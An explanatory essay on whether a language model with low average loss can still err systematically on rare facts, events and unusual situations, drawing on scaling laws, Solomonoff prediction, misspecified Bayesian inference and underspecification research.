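# Low Average Loss and Errors on Rare Cases: Can a Model Predict Well Overall and Still Be Wrong Where It Matters?

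## What average loss measures and what realizability means

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of writing. Its usual score is a single average over all its predictions. A good average does not guarantee that the model is right about any particular thing, least of all about things that rarely come up. What goes into the average determines whether a model can predict well overall and still be systematically wrong about rare facts, rare events and unusual situations.

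The score for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Average loss is the mean of these scores. For example, a model that gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three words that came next has an average loss of (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.07 nats. The score is close to zero when the model was confident and correct, and 13.8 nats when something happens that the model gave one chance in a million. Average loss is also called cross-entropy. Its exponential is perplexity, here about 2.9, which is the number of equally likely words that would produce the same loss.

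In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The argument rests on an old result that prediction and compression are equivalent, so a program that gives high probability to what comes next can also store it in few bits.

Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, because the next word is often open. Suppose that customers of a café order tea nine times in ten and coffee otherwise, with no way of telling who will order which. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.325 nats per order. A model that gives tea 0.8 and coffee 0.2 has an average loss of 0.362. The difference, 0.037 nats, is its excess loss. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) writes out the general identity, which holds for text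 as well as for images:

$$\text{average loss} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here *p* stands for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's. The entropy *H(p)* is the average loss from predicting with the true probabilities, and no predictor with the same information can achieve a lower one. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of *p/q* over outcomes drawn from *p*, and it is never negative. For a sequence of predictions, excess loss is the average KL divergence across the steps, which is how *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines reducible error.

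KL divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones on everything that can occur, so a model with exactly zero excess loss would make no errors on rare cases. The dispute is about excess losses that are small but positive. The average weights each input by its true frequency, so an input that makes up a millionth of the data contributes a millionth of its own error. The error on that input can therefore be at most a million times the excess loss.

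Excess loss can be estimated only as accurately as the floor. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes the floor to information that bears on the output but is missing from the input. Some of this information exists and could be supplied, as when a search tool fetches the document that answers a question, but some has no fixed value, such as the taste of a story's readers. Computer code has a floor too, because many programs meet the same specification and differ only in details such as variable names. A good part of average loss therefore comes from choices of wording where no answer is wrong.

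Nobody can compute the floor for real text, because nobody knows the true probabilities. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a bit is 0.69 nats, and a byte is roughly one English letter). The best model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638. If the floor is 0.593, Kimi's excess loss is about 0.044 bits per byte, or 7 percent of its total loss, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, with a loss of 0.682, has twice as much excess loss. But the paper also tries a floor of 0.638, which would make Kimi's excess loss zero. Excess loss on natural text is therefore a fairly rough estimate, whereas average loss can be measured directly.

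Both figures also depend on the data used to measure them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published losses come from one fixed dataset, which the company drew from its own codebase and kept out of training. Rare cases in that dataset are therefore cases that are rare in OpenAI's code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) observe in *Paloma* that evaluations commonly report perplexity on a single body of text that mixes many domains without separating them, and they built a benchmark that measures fit to 546 domains. Changing the data can have a large effect on even an ideal model's loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) considers image models trained on one photograph collection, YFCC100M, and tested on another, ImageNet. A model that matched the first collection perfectly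 would still have an excess loss on the second, equal to the KL divergence between the two.

### Realizability

A learning problem is realizable if some model in the learner's class matches the true process exactly. The class is the set of everything the learner could end up with. For a neural network of fixed design, that means every function that some setting of its parameters produces. Much of learning theory assumes realizability. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn by trial and error, Leike (2016) explicitly assumes that the data come from an unknown source within a known, countable class of candidates. This assumption makes it possible to prove guarantees about learning. A Bayesian agent, which starts with a weight on each candidate and shifts the weights as evidence arrives, learns to predict the other agents around it if its starting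 weights give their actual behaviour some positive probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

If no model in the class matches the true process, the problem is misspecified, and some error remains no matter how much data we collect. For example, a straight line fitted to the ages and heights of ten thousand pupils between five and eleven and one forty-year-old teacher will predict the pupils' heights well but put the teacher at over three metres. More records in the same proportions will not help, because no straight line can rise through childhood and then level off.

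The average error of that line is nonetheless small, and this is the situation that matters most for large models. A problem is approximately realizable on average if some model *q* in the class has a small excess loss:

$$\sum_x p(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where *p(x)* is how often the input *x* comes up and *ε* is a small number. Nothing in this condition fixes where the remaining error falls. It may lie thinly over everything, or it may all sit on the teacher.

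An agent that is part of the world it models can generally hope only to approximate that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast such an agent with a player of a video game, who stands outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. The embedded agent is smaller than its world and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Its hypotheses therefore leave out the true universe, and a number of theoretical guarantees no longer hold. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, argue in computational terms that an environment that simulates an agent necessarily has greater capacity than the agent, so making the agent larger never removes the constraint. The laws of a huge world could be short enough to fit in a small machine, but that does not mean the machine could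 work out their consequences in detail for a world that includes it and everything that reacts to its output. Exact models are still possible for small, closed subjects such as multiplication, but not for whatever people may write next. Exact realizability is therefore out of reach for a model of such text, and the practical question is how close the approximation needs to be.

### Three sources of error

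A trained model can miss the truth for reasons other than misspecification. Statisticians split excess loss into parts by placing two hypothetical models between the truth and the trained model: the best model in the class, and the model in the class that best fits the training data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the split as a sum of three differences in loss, each measured over the whole population of cases, not just the training data.

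| Source | The gap it measures | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | from the truth to the best model in the class | a larger or different class |
| Estimation error | from the best model in the class to the best fit to the training data | more, or more representative, data |
| Optimization error | from the best fit to the training data to the model that training delivers | longer or better training |

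Approximation error is the limit that the class itself imposes. People sometimes dismiss it for neural networks because, by universal approximation theorems, even a shallow network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, stress that these classical results give no rate, so they leave open how large the network must be. The survey reports two later theorems that do give rates. Barron's theorem bounds the average squared error, with an exponent that does not depend on the number of input variables. Yarotsky's bounds the largest error anywhere, and its rate depends heavily on the number of variables. For a function of 20 variables with two orders of smoothness, halving Yarotsky's bound takes about a thousand times as many parameters. The theorems concern different families of functions,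 so the contrast does not isolate the effect of requiring accuracy everywhere. Still, a network can have a guarantee on its average error without having one on its largest error.

Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample. Many models fit the sample about equally well but disagree elsewhere, and the sample gives little basis for choosing among them on something that appears in it once or not at all. Estimation error trades off against approximation error. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) explains that a larger model class usually brings the best available model closer to the truth but makes that model harder to identify with the same data. The paper quotes Bottou and Bousquet, who already called this trade-off "well known" in 2008.

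Optimization error remains because training is a long series of small adjustments that stops when the computing budget runs out or the developer decides to end it. Jiao and colleagues measure it on the training data, where it cannot be negative. Maier and colleagues measure it on the population and state that it cannot be negative there either, but it can be, because a run that stops early sometimes predicts new cases better than the exact best fit to the training data would. The sources of error can therefore offset one another, and engineers make use of this.

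Only approximation error is misspecification in the strict sense, but all three kinds of error can look the same to a user. Suppose a model gives the wrong founding year for a village school. The network may be too small to store such a minor fact along with everything else. The year may not appear in the training text, or it may appear twice, but training may have ended before the model learned it. Telling these causes apart takes experiments that vary model size, data and training length separately. Whether the error counts as misspecification also depends on how the model class is defined, since a fact that no network of a given size can hold may be easy for a network ten times larger to store.

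### Rare cases

How much this matters depends on how much of the data consists of rare items. In many collections, including the words of a language, the frequency of the *k*th most common item is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, or to 1 over some power of *k*. This pattern is called Zipf's law. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), facts in web text follow it approximately, with a small fraction occurring very often and most occurring rarely.

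Rare facts can together make up a large share of the data. Suppose there are a million facts with frequencies exactly proportional to 1/*k*. The thousand most common make up 52 percent of all mentions, and the other 999,000 make up the remaining 48 percent, although each accounts for less than one mention in 14,000. This share depends heavily on the exponent. If frequencies fall as 1/*k*² instead, everything outside the top thousand makes up about 0.06 percent. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) builds a theory on this kind of distribution. It treats excess loss as the sum of the remaining errors on separate patterns in the data, weighted by each pattern's frequency, and describes learning as a frontier that moves from common patterns to rare ones. The theory assumes that the patterns are separate and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law.

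A rare case is a kind of input with a small probability in the training data, and the tail is all rare cases together. Rare cases come in three kinds. A rare fact is something fixed that few texts mention, such as a small town's by-law on garden bonfires. A rare event is an outcome that seldom happens, such as a burst water main on a particular street tonight. The right prediction for a rare event is a small probability, and a model errs by making it far too small or too large. An unusual situation is an input whose parts may all be familiar but seldom appear together. Maier and colleagues mention image models that learn to recognize insects in photographs full of foliage and may then fail on atypical backgrounds, so they could miss a beetle on a kitchen counter. Badhe and colleagues similarly report that models falter when a speaker switches between two languages, even though they can handle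 each one separately. The kinds overlap, since a burst main also puts everyone on the street in an unusual situation.

A tail misfit is a systematic gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones on rare cases, whether it comes from the model class, the data or the training. There are three competing views on how much tail misfit should worry someone whose model has a low average loss. The first is that a sufficiently low average loss is close enough to having the true distribution in the model class, and that the remaining error will keep shrinking as models and data grow, following the regular curves known as scaling laws. The second is that average loss can stay low while serious errors on rare cases persist, because each such case counts for so little in the average. The third is that such errors are real, but developers and users can find them and contain the harm.

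## The view that low average loss is close enough

The case for relying on a low average loss starts from what a model must learn to reach one. Pachocki writes that the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A compressor that uses a model's predictions needs about −log₂ *q* bits to encode a token to which the model gave probability *q*. Models learn common words and phrases early, so further compression has to come from regularities that are harder to find. For example, to compress a file of multiplication problems with their answers, a program that uses only digit frequencies must store most of every answer. A program that can multiply needs to store almost none of the answer, even for a problem that occurs only once. If most knowledge works like this, whatever lowers the average loss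 also improves predictions on cases that were rare or absent in training.

Pachocki backs the argument with the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Base models have been trained to predict text (pretraining) but not yet to act as assistants. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the "log-perplexity" on OpenAI's chart is cross-entropy in natural logarithms, so the figures are average losses in nats per token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models have losses below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 shortens a compressed file by 23 percent and raises the typical probability of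 the correct token (the geometric mean) from 37 to 47 percent.

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and mathematical ability emerged as that loss fell, even though research mathematics is presumably a tiny part of a model's training data. This is encouraging for someone worried about rare cases. But the link between particular losses and particular abilities was drawn in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Ability also doesn't guarantee correct facts. A model that can prove a new theorem may still give the wrong closing time for a village library, because no general method will produce it.

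### Loss falls predictably with scale

If excess loss keeps shrinking as models and data grow, today's errors are a matter of time and money. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the final losses of their training runs with a formula that developers still use:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *L*₀ is an estimate of the floor, and the other two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the data grow, add up to the excess loss. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the five constants to minimize the distance between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, using a measure that keeps a few odd runs from dominating the fit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the fit used more than 400 models.

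*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the two exponents are about equal. A developer with a fixed computing budget therefore does best to keep the ratio of data to parameters roughly constant, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. If both exponents are 0.3, using ten times the parameters and ten times the data halves the excess loss. Computation grows with the product of *N* and *D*, so each halving takes a hundred times as much computation.

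In the formula, the loss approaches *L*₀ as scale grows, so a developer with enough scale can make the excess loss as small as desired. The error on a rare input is at most the excess loss divided by that input's share of the data, so this bound shrinks too. But a tight bound takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a model has an excess loss of 0.05 nats and its developer wants to guarantee an error below 0.1 nats on every one-in-a-million input. The excess loss must fall to a ten-millionth of a nat, which takes about 19 halvings, or 10³⁸ times the computation. The view therefore cannot rest on the average alone. It also needs the real errors on rare inputs to be far smaller than the bound, and whether they are depends on which skills and facts larger models learn.

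The formula is also less dependable for runs much larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in computation grew. The paper concluded that the formula was "not a great predictive model."

The losses of OpenAI's models have not fallen at a steady pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation organization METR, describe a fit of two straight lines to the company's chart of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 takes nearly three years at the earlier pace and under five months at the later one.

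This does not refute the scaling law, which relates loss to parameters and data, not to dates. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests an explanation consistent with the law: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with computing power to spare. Mowshowitz reports two doubts about the chart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks unlikely. The other doubt is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can change even when a model predicts the same text equally well. The plot Raschka asks for, with computation in place of dates, would be a better check on predictability.

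### Confident errors cost the most

Log loss penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, and the penalty has no upper limit. A model's loss on a prediction is 6.9 nats if it gave the actual outcome a probability of one in a thousand, 20.7 nats if it gave one in a billion, and infinite if it gave zero. A single infinite loss makes the average infinite, however rare the outcome. A model with a finite average loss over everything that can occur has therefore given some probability to every outcome that does occur. Training on log loss pushes a model to leave some probability for unlikely outcomes, which is an advantage over scores with a capped penalty, such as right-or-wrong exam marks.

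A rare outcome can carry a large penalty each time it occurs and still have little effect on the average loss. Suppose an outcome happens once in ten thousand cases and a model assigns it a probability of one in a billion. The model underestimates the probability by a factor of 100,000, but this adds only about 0.001 nats to its average loss. At the pace that Cotra and colleagues report for 2026, OpenAI's models improve by that much in under three days.

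The penalty also appears in a measured average only if the outcome occurs in the test data. A one-in-a-million outcome has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a test of a million independent cases. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI describes its held-out data as small. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that the true and measured averages can be far apart. A model trained on a finite sample may give zero probability to a possible event that is absent from the sample. Its expected excess loss can then be infinite for every sample size, while its measured loss is ordinary on a test set that also lacks the event.

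An infinite loss does not necessarily matter much in practice, either. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

### Solomonoff's bound

The mathematical ideal behind the view is a predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It is a Bayesian learner whose candidates are all the computer programs that could be producing the data. A program of *k* bits has a starting weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, and the learner predicts with the weighted mixture of them all. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts that Solomonoff published a first estimate of its error 14 years later. For a sequence of bits, the bound is

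$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K$$

where *M*ₜ is the predictor's probability that bit *t* is a one, *μ*ₜ is the true probability, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process.

The bound holds because the true process is one of the programs in the mixture, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The mixture therefore gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is at most *K* ln 2, no matter how long the sequence is. The average of that logarithm is the total excess loss over all predictions, which is therefore also at most *K* ln 2 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared gap between two probabilities is at most half the KL divergence, which gives the bound its factor of one half. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the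 bound as half the negative logarithm of the true process's weight, and *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) gives that negative logarithm as roughly *K* ln 2.

If the shortest program for the truth has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most 347, so the expected number of predictions that are off by one half is at most 1,386, however many predictions are made. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average, which allows a mistake that recurs once in every million predictions forever. A finite total rules that out, because the same error repeated without end would exceed any limit. So if the truth is in the class and the learner predicts with the ideal mixture, its errors on a rare kind of case cannot persist if that kind keeps recurring. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* extends the reasoning from predictions to decisions based on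 them, as long as the loss from each decision lies between zero and one.

The guarantee depends on realizability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the bounds assume the true process is in the class, which here includes any process a computer could simulate. This class is broad enough that someone could reasonably believe the world is in it. But no computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture, so every real predictor uses a far smaller class.

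The bound also doesn't determine when the errors occur. For a sequence with no randomness, the *Treatise* reports that the predictor's probability for the correct bit is within 1/*t* of 1 at all but a vanishing fraction of steps *t*. Yet Leike notes that this probability approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. The two results are compatible because some late surprises are easy to describe. "Carry on as before until step 10¹⁰⁰, then change" is a short program, so the predictor gives it a fair amount of weight at the start, and no evidence can count against it before that step. The predictor may therefore still make some of the permitted error when an unprecedented event occurs.

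Li and Teng ask how much of the guarantee still holds when a predictor only approximates the ideal mixture. Suppose the predictor's total loss over a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's by at most *η* bits. If the environment is drawn at random according to the mixture's weights, the approximation adds at most (ln 2)*η* to the expected total squared error. This supports the view, since a learner with nearly ideal average loss also has nearly ideal average error. In a single environment of weight *w*, however, the extra error can be of the order of *η*/*w*.

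Their proof builds such a case. Suppose an opening string has a probability of one in a million under the mixture but always occurs in one particular environment. The predictor is changed so that after this opening, and nowhere else, it gives even odds on each of the next 10,000 bits. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening comes up once in a million sequences, so the total excess loss is at most 0.01 bits. But if the environment that always starts this way has a weight of about one in a million and no randomness, the altered predictor has a total squared error of at least 2,500 there, while the ideal mixture's would be below 7. Li and Teng show that errors of this order are possible in infinitely many environments. They do not show that trained networks fail in this way, only that a small excess loss cannot rule it out.

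### Which situations the average covers

OpenAI's own code includes obscure bugs and little-used libraries but is unlikely to cover the side effects of a rare drug, so for most subjects the published losses are at best indirect evidence. Ivanov also cites the criticism that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so part of the fall in loss might reflect a better match between training and test data. Patel and Han (2026) treat this as a general obstacle in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They compared models trained on public datasets from different years, and scored them on benchmark questions because comparing their losses on one fixed dataset would have been unfair.

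Ivanov tested whether measuring loss on code rather than other data makes much difference. He computed the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of data correlated strongly, though the correlation between individual datasets was sometimes weaker. Average loss on code is therefore a fairly good guide to average loss on web text, but it doesn't show how well a model predicts rare cases in either.

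Li and Teng give a more useful condition for a change of setting. If no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as in training, the average extra error is at most of the order of log *C* + *Cη*. A general assistant whose users ask about roughly the same things people write about has a small *C*, so a low average may well be close enough. A clinic that uses the same model only for a disease that made up a millionth of its training has a *C* of a million, which makes the bound much weaker.

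### Capability at a fixed loss

Much of the published criticism of Pachocki's proposal has little to do with rare cases. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company and published its own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development, partly because loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from feedback on their outputs to solve problems and act as assistants.

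The figures bear this out. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. It gives these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Average loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

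GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

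These results show that models can be more capable than their loss suggests, but not whether they are wrong about rare things. Two other concerns are about policy. Kaplan worries that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and companies' loss levels can't be compared because each company measures loss on its own code.

Another of Kaplan's objections does apply to rare cases. According to oaoage, Kaplan points out that developers can change the average loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. A developer could thus lower the average by improving the model's predictions of layout and boilerplate, without improving its predictions on rare inputs at all. The average would look the same as if the model had learned something new about those inputs.

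Reinforcement learning also changes the probabilities a model gives, so the base model's loss does not describe the assistant that people use. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have practically the same base-model loss but very different abilities, so finding out how o3 handles a rare case requires testing o3 on it.

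## The view that low average loss can hide errors on rare cases

Pachocki would compare models by a single average. The objection is that such an average puts almost no limit on a model's errors in any one rare kind of case, such as car trips on black ice. If *p*ₖ is the probability of kind *k* and *ε*ₖ is the model's average KL divergence from the truth on that kind, the excess loss *ε* and the limit it sets are:

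$$\varepsilon = \sum_k p_k\,\varepsilon_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon_k \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p_k}$$

The bound holds because no term in the sum can be negative. A model that is perfect on everything except kind *k* reaches the bound, so tightening it requires further assumptions about the model.

If the excess loss is 0.01 nats and a kind of input makes up one millionth of the data, the error on that kind can be as large as 10,000 nats. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion has an error of 20.7 nats, so a limit of 10,000 is too high to rule out any error that matters. Real models probably have more than 0.01 nats of excess loss. The estimate for Kimi-K2-Base is 0.044 bits per byte, or about 0.12 nats per token if a token averages four bytes.

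The inequality also limits how common an error of a given size can be. For an excess loss of 0.01 nats and questions with one right answer, the limits are:

| Probability the model gives the right answer | Error (nats) | Largest share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 in 69 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 in 230 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1 in 690 |
| one in a billion | 20.7 | 1 in 2,070 |

A low average loss limits the average error on rare cases if they make up a large share of predictions. If the overall average error is 0.01 nats and rare facts account for 48 percent of predictions, the average error on those predictions can be at most about 0.02 nats. But most of the words in a passage about an obscure village are ordinary words. If only one token in 200 depends on knowing a rare fact, the average error on those tokens can be as high as 2 nats, which means the model typically gives the right token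 a probability of about 14 percent.

### A model with one accident rate

A learner can minimize its average loss and still be wrong on rare cases. Suppose an insurer's model estimates the probability that a car trip will end in an accident, but must give every trip the same estimate. The true probability is 0.001 in ordinary conditions, which account for 99.9 percent of trips, and 0.5 on black ice, which accounts for the other 0.1 percent. No single estimate matches both, so the problem is misspecified.

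If *m* is the overall share of trips that end in an accident and *q* is the model's rate, the average loss is −*m* ln *q* − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* equals *m*. Here *m* is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.0015. The rate that minimizes average loss is therefore about 1.5 times the true rate in ordinary conditions, but only about 1/330 of the true rate on ice.

| Condition | Share of trips | True rate | Model's rate | Error (nats) | Contribution to excess loss |
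|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Black ice | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 2.56 | 0.00256 |

The total excess loss is about 0.0027 nats, and 96 percent of it comes from one trip in a thousand.

More data does not help, because the model cannot separate icy trips from the rest. A million trips include about a thousand on ice, of which about 500 end in accidents, so counting the icy trips separately would show an accident rate of about one half. Without that separation, further records only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.15 percent. The model is even calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often accidents happen, because it gives every trip a 0.15 percent chance of an accident and 0.15 percent of trips end in one.

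An insurer who knew that the floor was 0.0086 nats would see from the model's loss of 0.0112 nats that something was wrong. But the floor is usually unknown. And if accident forecasts made up only a thousandth of a larger model's predictions, this error would add less than three millionths of a nat to that model's excess loss.

### Bayesian learning with the wrong candidates

Solomonoff's predictor makes only a finite total error because the true process is among its candidates. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) studies a Bayesian learner whose candidates may not include the true process, and shows that under certain conditions its weights end up on a limited set of candidates as the data grow. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that the weights concentrate near the candidates with the least KL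 divergence from the true distribution. These candidates also have the lowest average loss, so a Bayesian learner with unlimited data arrives at the same answer as training on average loss.

In the accident example, a Bayesian insurer starts with some weight on every accident rate between 0 and 1, and after each trip multiplies each rate's weight by the probability of the outcome under that rate. Predicting 0.0015 gives an average loss only 0.00011 nats per trip lower than predicting 0.001, but over a million trips the difference adds up to about 108 nats, which favours 0.0015 by a factor of around 10⁴⁷. The evidence against 0.5, the true rate on ice, is far stronger. The insurer becomes more and more certain of a rate that is wrong in both conditions, and continues to make a squared error of about 0.25 on every icy trip.

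A learner does not always converge to the best candidate. Berk showed that the final set can contain several candidates and that the weights among them need not settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a learner that has two equally bad candidates and may put nearly all its weight on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only a 40 percent and a 60 percent chance of heads. After 10,000 tosses, an ordinary surplus of 100 heads over tails produces odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for the second candidate, and later tosses can reverse those odds. If one candidate is better, the learner may take longer to find it than in a realizable problem. The paper also reports a result by Grünwald and Langford for classification with an infinite-dimensional model, in which the learner forever keeps most of its weight on a changing set of bad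 candidates.

Researchers in this field often assume that the learner starts by giving some weight to candidates close to the best one. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where this is not enough for convergence. But Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that convergence holds under mild assumptions for exponential models, a family that includes the accident model with its single unknown rate. Large neural networks do not belong to that family, and developers do not train them by exact Bayesian updating, so the theorems are only a rough guide to how more data would affect them.

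### Equal scores and different behaviour

A flexible model class that contains the truth is not misspecified, but training may still fail to find the right model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

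D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic that follows a standard textbook model exactly. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not *β* and *D* separately. For example, a ten-day illness with *β* = 0.3 per day and a one-day illness with *β* = 1.2 both grow at 0.2 per day. In the textbook model, however, the first peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5 percent. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting value for *D* in the fitting program determined the forecast, and that some forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude. The problem is realizable, and all the forecasts have practically the same loss on early data.

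They then tested for the same effect in large image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that controls the randomness in training. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained model, varying only the randomness in the last stage of training. They evaluated every copy on an ordinary test and several stress tests, including corrupted versions of the ordinary test images and ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

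| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on corrupted ones. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images. Copies of BiT, a larger and more broadly trained network, were more consistent but still differed on 6 and 25 percent.

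Most of the accuracy loss in these tests was common to all the copies, though. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average, while the copies typically differed by only a few points. Underspecification, as far as changing the seed can reveal it, therefore explains the differences between copies but not the loss they share.

The medical results are closer to the rare cases that would worry a user. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic could not have told from the standard scores which of the two to prefer for a new camera.

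In a similar experiment with skin conditions, accuracy varied more between copies of the model within some skin types than it did overall. But the test set had only 109 images of one skin type, too few for a reliable result. Of the skin types with larger samples, only one showed variation that chance did not easily explain. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

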